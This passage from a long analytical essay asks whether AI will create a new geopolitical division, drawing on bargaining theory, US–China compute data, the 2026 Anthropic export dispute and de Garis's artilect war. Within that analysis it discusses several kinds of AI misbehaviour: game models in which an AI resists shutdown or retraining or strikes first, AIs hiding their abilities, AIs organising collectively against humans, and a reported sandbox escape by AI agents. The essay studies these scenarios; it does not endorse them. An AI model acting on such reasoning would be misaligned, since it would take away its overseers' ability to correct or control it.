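War is wasteful even in the worst of these cases. The AI side gets only 0.32 from it, so both sides would be better off if humans received 1.4 over the two periods and AIs received 0.6. But once the AI side is strong, nothing stops it from demanding more than it promised to take. The example assumes that the AI side dictates the later terms. If humans could dictate them, they could keep 0.36 of the second pot. Peace would then be worth up to 1.36 to humans, so they would have no reason to attack.

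Fearon's own model has no final period. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rising side's chance of winning now and later, c the declining side's cost of war, and δ the weight, between 0 and 1, that both sides give to each period compared with the one before. The declining side attacks at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The more the sides care about the future, the smaller the rise in one side's power needed to cause war. Fearon stresses that the declining side may fear the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack. In 1914, for example, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would follow a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, and that Austria would have to put up with it.

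Goldstein thinks AI could shift power more suddenly than anything in the history of war between states. AI models improve predictably with more data and computing power, but some abilities appear abruptly, after earlier models showed almost no sign of them. AI systems can also help build better AI systems, which could accelerate progress. A sudden shift in power is more dangerous than a gradual one because rivals may have no time to adjust a deal step by step.

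Some things humans and AIs might bargain over would change the balance of power between them. If an AI agreed to humans' demand for an off-switch, it would be weaker in every later negotiation, so it couldn't count on humans to ask for nothing more. Finland faced this problem in 1939, when Stalin wanted some small islands to help defend Leningrad. One of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they expected him to use the islands to put more pressure on them, and Finland and the Soviet Union went to war. Giving AIs a right to improve themselves would raise the same problem for humans, because even limited self-improvement would strengthen the AIs.

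The comparison with rising states is imperfect. Germany could not control how fast Russia built railways, but people decide how many data centres to build and which models to train. They can slow the growth of AI without a war if competing companies and governments all do so. They can also shut down a weak AI without fighting it. But an AI that expects a shutdown has a reason to hide its abilities or act first. Goldstein notes the same of rising powers in general.

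### Limits on a war

Goldstein's other commitment problem concerns how far a war goes once it has begun. He describes the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to do the same. The first number in each cell is the value to the side choosing the row:

| | Other side wages total war | Other side wages limited war |
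|---|---|---|
| **Total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides prefer a limited war to a total one. But if only one side holds back, it gets nothing, so each has to guess what the other will do. With these values, holding back makes sense only if the other side is at least 50% likely to do the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems with focal points, solutions that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. People who have to name the same positive number without talking to each other tend to say 1. In war, a coastline, a river, or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons can serve as a focal point. Focal points usually need some symmetry, as when each side spares the other's cities partly because it has cities of its own.

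Goldstein thinks that much of this symmetry would be missing between humans and AIs:

- Any general-purpose AI might be able to fight, so there may be no AI civilians to spare in exchange for human ones.
- AIs may have no territory with borders, and their data centres may be inside human cities.
- Distance, which helps to keep the peace between states on different continents, may not protect either side.
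- The usual distinctions between kinds of weapons may mean little to software.

The argument is less convincing than the one about power shifts because it explains why a war might escalate, but not why it would start. Fearon also doubts that two parties would have much trouble with a stag hunt, because they could talk to each other. There is also some symmetry between the two sides, since data centres, chip factories and power stations have locations, and both sides would need electricity. An agreement to spare power stations would be easy to understand, and AIs trained on human writing would know about the Geneva Conventions.

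### How AIs could become a side

For any of this to happen, AIs must be able to act together. Goldstein suggests they could learn this in stages. They might begin with strikes against companies that use AI workers, then pool money for research that benefits all of them. They could make joint decisions by online voting. They might also set up police forces to protect AIs from hostile humans and other AIs, and later collect taxes to fund the police. Large companies run by AIs could serve some of the same purposes, and cryptocurrencies would let AIs hold money without a human bank.

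An AI government is one possible result, but Goldstein doesn't think war requires one. Most wars today are civil wars, and AIs could likewise rebel within a country whose government and companies exploit them, perhaps as loosely coordinated guerrillas. States with weak institutions would be most vulnerable, and a successful revolt in one could produce an AI state that later fought other countries. Goldstein says his analysis also applies to a single very powerful AI or a swarm of identical ones, because the structure of the game matters more than how the players are organized.

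How AIs organize, however, matters a great deal to whether they form a fault line. A revolt by AIs in one country might be about conditions in that country, as many human revolts are. It would become a fault line war only if outsiders took sides according to whether they were AIs or humans. Goldstein shows how AIs could build institutions, but he doesn't show that AIs from rival companies or countries would want to share them. Experiments on how AI models treat one another are better evidence on that point.

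### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein's proposals follow from the causes of war he identifies. To reduce disagreement about who would win, he recommends better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how models work, war games that involve AI, and models that analyse data much as humans do. To limit power shifts, he would cap the growth of AI capabilities and restrict the use of AI to improve AI. To create focal points, he suggests separating civilian AIs from military ones or publishing "price lists" that match each human city with a computing cluster. He also considers giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that any war would be about its borders.

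Some proposals concern collective action among AIs. AIs might find it harder to coordinate if developers gave them very different designs. States could also give AIs some legal and political rights, so that the AIs identify with existing countries. And because democracies have rarely fought each other, Goldstein would like AIs to take part in democratic politics, either within human states or in a democratic state of their own.

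These remedies would have different effects on a human–AI division. A separate AI state would give that division a border and a government. AIs that identified with existing states would weaken it, but they might make conflicts between those states more dangerous. Making AIs think like humans should help the two sides understand each other, but it is in tension with making AIs think differently from one another, which should keep them from uniting.

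### Contract and property rights for AIs

Goldstein also recommends trade, an idea he developed with Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that people would be safer if AIs could make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Companies already have these rights, and the argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

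Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company will want to retrain or replace it, and the AI will have a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein reduce the situation to a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. For the AI, it means taking away people's ability to interfere. The payoffs are only illustrative:

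| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of 0 against an aggressive one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

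Several obvious solutions fail. Threatening the AI with punishment adds nothing if it already expects humans to shut it down. The sides could sign a contract not to attack, but after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be shut down would work. Humans would give something up and get nothing directly in return, so AIs would expect them to withdraw the right. Whether it works also depends too much on the exact payoffs. If the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent were 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI enough to keep it obedient and still do better than by leaving it alone.

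Ordinary contracts benefit both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. Salib and Goldstein assign each trade a payoff of 3 for each side. A side that destroys its partner gives up all future trades. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than a successful surprise attack would bring.

This makes peace more attractive, but a side that expects to be attacked still does better to attack (1,000) than to keep trading (0). Trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which peace depends on trust. If future trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a side should keep trading as long as it thinks there is at least a one-in-six chance that the other will do the same. If trade is worth only 5,001, it has to be about 99.9% sure.

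Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just raise the number of trades needed. But if the value of each successive trade falls by more than 0.06%, their total value never reaches 5,000. This would rule out peace through one large deal a year, though perhaps not through millions of small deals a day.

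Fearon gives another reason for doubt with the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet repeatedly doesn't restrain them, because a dead man can't retaliate. Salib and Goldstein can answer that the survivor loses a trading partner, but that loss deters an attack only if the partner is worth keeping.

Salib and Goldstein think humans could remain useful even to an AI that was better at everything. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in legal fees. She instead hires an accountant who takes twice as long but charges only $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and use the chips for something more valuable. But an AI short of energy, which people also need, might prefer to seize the energy and let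 them die. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail in that case.

Human history gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But in these cases neither side was close to being able to do all of the other's work. If humans could foresee that AIs would one day no longer need them, they would expect trade to end and might attack before it did. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation in their model requires trade to have no fixed end.

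### Two sides or many

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He compares a much stronger AI to a person stepping on an anthill, who has no reason to bargain because the fight would do them almost no harm. Under the formula for the bargaining range, if the AI side would win 99% of the time and war would destroy only 1% of what the two sides are dividing, the AI side's share must be between about 98% and 99%. Humans could keep at most about 2%, and if they believed their chance of winning was 5% rather than 1%, no deal would be possible. The theory is therefore most useful for a period in which AIs are strong enough to resist humans but not strong enough to defeat them easily, and nobody knows how long such a period would last.

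Both of Goldstein's papers also treat humans and AIs as two unified sides with conflicting goals. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the AI side may really be unified. The first AGI might exist in millions of copies that share goals and act as one, and its success might discourage investment in others. But several companies are racing to build AGI, and a company or government that fell behind would have strong reasons to continue, if only to avoid depending on a rival's system.

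Humans are even less likely to act as one. An unfinished reply to Salib and Goldstein, posted on an online forum in 2025, models the company that built the AGI in place of humanity. At first, the AGI depends on the company's computers and staff, and the company needs the AGI to keep up with its competitors. With the payoffs chosen in the reply, peace and mutual attack are both stable outcomes. Once the AGI can survive without the company, attacking becomes the AGI's best choice whatever the company does, and only mutual attack is stable. If a government takes the company's place and each side depends heavily on the other, peace is again possible.

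These payoffs are as invented as Salib and Goldstein's, but they show that the danger depends on which humans the AI faces and how much the two need each other. The reply still models only two players at a time, so it can't show what a rival company or government would do. Any model with only humans on one side and AIs on the other rules out by assumption that China would back an American AI's rebellion.

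Bargaining theory can explain why humans and AIs might fight if they were already rivals, but it cannot show that they would become rivals. It applies equally well to two countries, each with AI systems that faithfully serve it. Salib and Goldstein point out that if two groups of humans in conflict each had an AI that served only their own interests, the AIs would be in conflict too. A sudden gain in one country's AI power could tempt the other to attack before it was too late, even if no AI had any goals of its own.

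## The view that AI deepens the divisions that already exist

Many analysts expect AI to strengthen or weaken existing actors without adding a new one. They can hold this view and still think AI is as important as Amodei does. Oil also made some countries rich and others vulnerable, but the wars over it were between states. These analysts disagree about where the main division lies, with some focusing mainly on states and others on cultures or technology companies.

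### Computing power and the balance between states

Advanced AI requires huge data centres, a lot of money and many skilled people. The United States and China already have the most of all three, which is why RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025) describes the AI race as "layered atop, rather than distinct from, existing power structures". According to the commentary, middle powers have little chance of leapfrogging into the top rank. Most smaller countries will have to accept conditions that the two big powers set, although Taiwan, for example, could create a bottleneck because it makes crucial chips. AI may also widen economic gaps. The commentary cites a projection by the consultancy PwC in which China's productivity gains from AI are up to 9.4 times Latin America's.

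The commentary's suggestion that human-level AI might be decades away is now outdated. Many leaders of AI companies expect current methods to keep working, which could bring AI that surpasses humans in every field within three to five years. But faster progress could strengthen the argument about states. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal points out that if models keep requiring vast energy and capital, and also help to build better models, the countries that are behind may never catch up.

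Computing power is the easiest of these advantages to measure. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10% to China (including the chips China makes itself), and the remaining 18% to all other countries. Smuggled chips may have made up about a third of China's total by the end of 2025, though estimates vary widely. Epoch AI expects the Chinese chip maker Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as its American competitor Nvidia.

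Ownership is even more lopsided. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

The models are much closer. In March 2026, the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), which summarizes the university's annual report on AI. The table's 2025 figures come from the same report, as reported by The Next Web (2026), and its 2024 figures come from Segal.

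| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 |

Private investment figures leave out government money, which matters more in China. China has nearly matched the best American models with about a seventh of the computing power, so a lead in chips does not guarantee an equal lead in AI. Europe, with three notable models in 2024, is far behind both countries.

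These figures show who has AI power, but a fault line also depends on which side other countries support. If AI deepened the rivalry between the United States and China in this sense, other countries would increasingly have to choose between American and Chinese technology, and their choices would follow their existing alliances. Europe does not fit this pattern neatly because, as Semafor reported in July 2026, it fears becoming dependent on both superpowers.

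### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks analysts pay too much attention to who invents a technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains from a general-purpose technology mainly by using it throughout its economy, rather than by dominating a new industry and collecting most of the profits before others catch up, as the usual account holds. Electricity, for instance, made countries richer mainly through its use in thousands of factories that didn't generate it. That took decades, and the countries that spread it most widely gained the most.

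In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals such as synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding argues this was because Americans were better at spreading new machine tools and production methods from one industry to another. They had more schools that trained ordinary mechanical engineers, and common technical standards made it easier to copy what worked. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chips, but the United States spread computing more widely through its economy and stayed ahead.

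Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the first country to build AGI may not gain the most from it. It also predicts that power will shift slowly, which would make war less likely by Fearon's reasoning.

It is unclear whether the United States or China is ahead by Ding's standard. China installs more industrial robots, and Frederick Kempe, head of the Atlantic Council, thinks it is moving ahead in applying AI to robotics and manufacturing. But Ding has argued that China is generally worse at spreading technologies than at producing them. Ding's theory is more encouraging for middle powers than RAND's commentary. Segal reports that these countries hope to benefit from spreading AI through their economies even if they can't build the best models.

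AI may also be an exception to Ding's pattern. Electricity spread slowly partly because people had to redesign factories and train engineers. An AI that can do an engineer's work could help with its own adoption, which would shorten the delay and make it more valuable to have the best model first.

### The race to AGI

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines whether competition over AGI could lead to war. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned its papers. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how close their rivals are and may miscalculate. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries that fear losing cut corners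 on safety.

In his contribution to the collection, Fearon argues that there are limits to what a country could gain from winning. He thinks AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another, because no country could test such an attack under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect them from computer networks. Even a country with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He is more worried that AGI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

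If Fearon is right, American and Chinese leaders have less reason to attack before the other side gets AGI, but this will only restrain them if they believe it. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they think a technology can do, so a government might start a war to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies cooperate through an "AI cartel", because an ordinary arms control treaty would be hard to enforce. Military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets. The cartel's members would agree on ways to tell military systems from civilian ones, such as watermarks or separate hardware, and companies that refused could lose access to profitable markets.

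A cartel of this kind would not require anyone to regard AI as an enemy. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties because they feared each other. Cooperation between the United States and China on AI would therefore not by itself show that the two countries see AI as a third party.

### Rival digital cultures

Harari warns of AI mercenaries who could take power from their employers, but he also supplied the best-known image of AI dividing humans from one another. His book *Nexus* (2024) describes a "Silicon Curtain" between rival digital empires with separate software, data and rules. The code on someone's phone would determine which side they lived on, and people on opposite sides would find it increasingly hard to understand each other. Harari adds that the curtain might instead separate all humans from AI systems that rule them.

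In *The Middle Kingdom Vs. Silicon Valley*, a 2023 essay in Noema, Berggruen and Gardels base a similar prediction on values. They expect AI to develop around two centres, with other countries in between. The Chinese government wants to control AI to maintain social stability, and its regulators demanded that AI-generated content embody "core socialist values". OpenAI described AI as an extension of individual human wills. Berggruen and Gardels argue that AI, unlike electricity, will take on the outlook of the civilization it comes from. They therefore expect it to intensify conflicts over values.

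Berggruen and Gardels also quote a forecast that Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese AI investor, made around 2018. Lee expected China's technology zone to cover Southeast Asia, Africa and part of South America, and the American zone to cover North America, Australia and Europe. Berggruen and Gardels observe that, with Russia added to China's zone, these zones nearly match the division between countries that joined the Western sanctions over Ukraine and those that did not.

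The match supports the claim that AI follows existing divisions, but it makes the role of culture harder to establish, because someone who knew only which countries had joined the sanctions could have drawn much the same map. Statistical tests of Huntington's theory had the same problem, since civilizations overlap with alliances and geography.

In *After The AI Revolution*, also published in Noema, Dreyer expects American and Chinese cultures to grow more different, but not necessarily to fight. Dreyer, who lives in Shanghai, compares AI to a prism that separates light into different colours. He argues that American companies pursue breakthroughs without asking what they are for, while the Chinese government wants to use AI to raise living standards. AI could diagnose patients and tutor children in villages with too few doctors and teachers, but it would also help the state watch everyone.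 Dreyer considers it far-fetched that either country would attack Taiwan's chip industry. If he is right, the growing difference between the two societies would not by itself create a fault line.

*Technocultural Pluralism* (Osoba, 2020) is the most direct application of Huntington's theory. It argues that technology cultures can clash much as Huntington thought civilizations would, and that attitudes to privacy are especially important in the development of AI. European privacy law is much stricter than American law, so one would expect friction between Europe and the United States as well, not only between China and the West.

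The cultural accounts also have to explain why people so readily use AI from the other side. In GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer notes that startups already widely use Chinese models because they are cheaper than American ones and increasingly competitive. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked Washington to restrict the use of powerful new Chinese models in the United States. There would be little need for restrictions if people strongly preferred their own civilization's AI. A Silicon Curtain may still divide the two sides, but governments and companies would have to impose it. Experiments that find different values in Chinese and American models would not show that their users take sides.

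### Technology companies as sovereigns

Bremmer has long argued that technology companies are geopolitical actors. In 2021, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* summarized his theory of a "technopolar" world, in which these companies compete with states for influence. He argued that the companies are sovereign over digital space because they own it and write its rules. After rioters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, five companies acted without any government telling them to. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that the rioters had used.

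Older companies such as the East India Company also had great influence, but Bremmer says they operated in physical space and through governments. He sorts today's companies into three types. Globalist companies want states to leave them alone so that they can sell everywhere, nationalist ones ultimately serve their home country, and techno-utopian ones hope to replace states. He concedes to his critics that governments can restrain the companies if they choose to, because data centres and employees are in places that states control.

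Bremmer's most striking example is from the war in Ukraine, where Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept the country online in 2022 with its Starlink satellites. In his 2025 article *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer writes that Musk later refused to extend the service to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships, and that the Pentagon couldn't change his mind. By the time he wrote the article, Bremmer thought that states and companies were merging rather than simply competing. Governments had restricted the chip trade and supported favoured companies, while Musk and others had gained power inside the US government. Bremmer described the United States as increasingly technopolar and China as a country where technology companies serve the Communist Party.

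In early June 2026, Bremmer wrote in *The world is on fire. Why are markets so calm?* that AI companies were "functioning as sovereign geopolitical players in their own right". Days later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models.

### Who yielded to whom in 2026

Anthropic had already clashed with the government that year. *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, traces the dispute to a July 2025 agreement in which the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Schneier on Security, 2026) compares this stage to ordinary procurement, in which a buyer and a supplier are free to disagree.

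On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before. Hegseth also seemed to threaten to stop the Pentagon's suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) calls that threat a potential death sentence, because Anthropic depends on companies such as Amazon and Nvidia.

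Neither side gave way. Anthropic sued, and one federal court blocked the designation while another refused to suspend it. The company kept its restrictions but could not get new contracts with the Pentagon. Duffy recounts in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon. A company can refuse a government's demands, but it has less leverage if the government can turn to a competitor.

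The argument over Mythos, a Claude model that can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software, began differently, with a company's decision about who could use it. Anthropic initially limited access to a small group, mainly American companies and government agencies. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported in May that European banks, software companies and governments could not use it to test their defences. This comes close to what Bremmer means by sovereignty, since a private company was deciding which countries could prepare for a new kind of cyberattack. But Anthropic was not entirely free to decide. When it wanted to give more organizations access, the White House objected that the company lacked the computing power, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

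On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 along with Fable 5, a public version with restrictions on cyberattacks. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone. The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* reported that the company complied but publicly disputed the government's reasons.

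Another company, Amazon, seems to have helped bring about the order. Its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and it was in contact with the government beforehand. But Hoefer (2026) warns in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that accounts of what caused the order conflict and that the government has not published its letter.

The government had recently suggested it would not do anything like this. An executive order earlier in June had set up voluntary testing and explicitly avoided a licensing system, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted. The Commerce Department instead used export control law, which it had never before applied to access to an AI model, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

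The restrictions did not last long. The department allowed "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 on 26 June (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*) and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

On balance, the companies yielded more than the government did, although the reversal can be read as a victory for Anthropic. Fried cites reports that, before the reversal, Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to let the government examine future models before their release. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without receiving a similar order. Commercial pressure may well have shortened the ban. Jagannathan (2026), in *Techno-feudal giants worldwide have upended the state-corporation balance*, argues that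 the United States softened such restrictions because no country competing for dominance can risk hurting its main commercial interests.

European governments had no comparable way to put pressure on either Anthropic or Washington. According to Fried, a French government advisory council called the shutdown "the materialization of the kill switch", meaning that the United States had shown it could cut Europe off. Anthropic still had some discretion, apparently deciding case by case which early users could keep an older preview of Mythos. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* noted that American security companies kept their access while a European agency did not.

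The technopolar thesis therefore describes Anthropic's relations with Europe better than its relations with the United States. In 2023, Berggruen and Gardels wrote that if the European Union had a problem with GPT-4, it would call the company, not Washington. In June 2026, calling Anthropic would not have restored Europe's access. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had goals that its home government did not share, which is one mark of an actor, but the government could severely limit its autonomy.

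The case is also evidence against culture as the main dividing line. The June order separated Americans from foreigners and treated a French bank like a Chinese one, even though Huntington would have put the French and the Americans in the same civilization. The controls lasted only 18 days, so they don't prove Washington will generally treat its allies this way, but European governments now have to plan for the possibility.

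### Whether AI stays under its owner's direction

Those who see AI as a party in world politics reply to all of these accounts that an AI agent, unlike oil or steel, makes plans, so it may not stay under its owner's direction. GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (August 2026) presented Bremmer's comments on a recent example, in which AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bremmer compared this to the "paperclip problem", in which an AI pursues one goal so single-mindedly that it causes harm nobody intended.

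If such cases become common, figures on computing power will be a poor guide to national power. A country that owns most of the world's AI is the most powerful only if that AI does what the country wants. If it doesn't, the country may instead be the most vulnerable. Dreyer allows for this when he writes that the United States will "use, or be used by, AGI".

The Mythos shutdown is some evidence on the other side, because Anthropic turned off its best models everywhere within hours. But it could do so because the models ran on computers it controlled. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and several Chinese companies release their models for download. Turning off an AI that had copied itself to other people's computers would also be much harder.

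But an escape does not by itself create a new party, because Beijing might still blame Washington for what an American AI agent did. GZERO Media's *The real risk of AI is how humans use it* quotes Bremmer as saying, even after the Hugging Face incident, that "we are the ones with the power". The view that AI is only a resource would be harder to defend if an American system kept working against American interests despite its makers' efforts to stop it, and served no other country's interests either.

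## The view that the new division runs between people, over AI

Some writers expect the question of whether to build AI that surpasses humans to divide people within countries, as the Cold War did. Italy had communists and Poland had anti-communists, because the Cold War was a conflict over ideas as well as a conflict between governments.

### De Garis's artilect war

The most extreme version of this view comes from Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains in Japan, the United States and China. He thinks the question of whether to build "artilects", or artificial intellects, will dominate this century's politics, much as the question of who should own capital dominated the last century's. An artilect is a machine with trillions of trillions of times the mental capacity of a person. De Garis first set out his view in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), developed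 it in a 2005 book, *The Artilect War*, and later condensed the book into a paper with the same title.

He expects people to form three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects, which they see as the next step in evolution and almost as gods. Terrans want to forbid them, because an artilect might come to see people as pests. Cyborgists want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. Some Cyborgists hope this would prevent a conflict, since everyone could become an artilect. But Terrans see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect, and would treat both as enemies.

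De Garis argues that these camps will go to war:

1. Commercial competition and the military rivalry between the United States and China make it very hard to stop the development of artilects.
2. As machines approach human intelligence, people take sides and form political parties.
3. Feelings run higher than in past wars, because the survival of the species is at stake rather than the survival of a country.
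4. The Terrans can't wait until artilects exist, because by then they would lose. They decide to kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people.
5. The Cosmists see this coming and arm themselves.
6. The two sides fight with late 21st-century weapons, and billions of people die.

De Garis was wrong about some of the technology. He expected handheld devices that store one bit on each atom by about 2020, and he thought engineers would need neuroscience to make machines intelligent. But his political argument depends only on people seeing machines as a threat to humanity, and many already do. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 American adults from 24 to 27 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

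It is more doubtful that high stakes lead to strong feelings. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue. More voters might name it now, because the survey took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before several AI researchers issued public warnings in September.

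The Terrans' first strike is a case of Fearon's commitment problem. They are the declining side, and they attack because the Cosmists can't credibly promise to stop. But de Garis gives them hardly any options between doing nothing and mass murder. He expects a world government to exist by mid-century and the Terrans to seize it in a coup. A government with the power to hunt down millions of Cosmists could presumably close their laboratories instead. A ban would be harder to enforce if rival states still existed, or if building an artilect took only a few computers.

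The camps might also separate. In a 1997 online post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined AIs moving into space and leaving Earth alone for a time. That might not reassure the Terrans, since the AIs could come back.

De Garis estimated the death toll by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. No war since 1945 has been as deadly as the Second World War, and in any case the curve can't show whether there will be a war over AI.

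The sides are also less evenly matched than he thought. When de Garis asked audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, they usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. But people who attend a talk on artificial brains are not typical. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a poll of American adults. Only 5% wanted companies to develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible, while 64% thought nobody should develop it until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. Many people therefore hold a conditional view that is neither Cosmist nor Terran. De Garis noticed that most people, including him, were ambivalent.

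### What turns a disagreement into a cleavage

Political scientists have a way to tell whether a disagreement will last. In *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (1967), Lipset and Rokkan traced Western Europe's parties to conflicts between capitals and outlying regions, church and state, landowners and industry, and employers and workers. These conflicts came from the creation of nation states and the Industrial Revolution, and they still shaped elections in the 1960s.

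In 1990, Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair set three conditions for calling such a conflict a cleavage. It must have a social base, meaning that the sides differ in something like class or religion as well as in opinion. The people on each side must share values and a sense of who they are. Organisations such as unions or churches must also support them. For example, a Belgian miner in 1950 might have belonged to the working class, called himself a socialist, and relied on a union and a workers' benefit society.

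Hooghe and Marks (2024), in *How Does the Education Cleavage Stack Up Against the Classic Cleavages*, think this test is too strict for modern politics. They keep only the social base and its lasting link to a party. In their view, a new cleavage forms when a shock permanently changes the prospects of particular groups and parties form around those groups. They argue that the shift to a knowledge economy has done this to people with and without higher education. Most people's education is settled early in life and is hard to change later. Huntington said much the same of civilizations, but people can change their minds about AI quickly.

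Hooghe and Marks measure a party's social base with an index that subtracts a group's share of all voters from its share of the party's voters. Let S be the group's share of all voters, A the share of the group who vote for the party, and V the party's share of the whole vote. The group then makes up C = S × A / V of the party's voters, and the index is C − S. If workers are 60% of voters, and a socialist party wins 40% of workers and 30% of all voters, workers make up 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 80% of its voters, and the index is 20 points.

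### The social base

There is no party for or against AI, but one can apply the formula to opinions. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports a survey of 1,001 registered voters from 17 to 20 April 2026. Overall, 43% approved of AI, compared with 54% of those in households with incomes of at least $100,000. If 40% of voters live in such households, then so do about 50% (0.4 × 0.54 / 0.43) of the voters who approve of AI. The index is then 10 points, half as high as in the socialist party example.

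Age makes less difference. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 57% of adults, and 65% of those under 30, called AI bad for society. If a fifth of adults are under 30, the index is only about 3 points. In a September survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), opinions did not closely follow age or party. People who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways.

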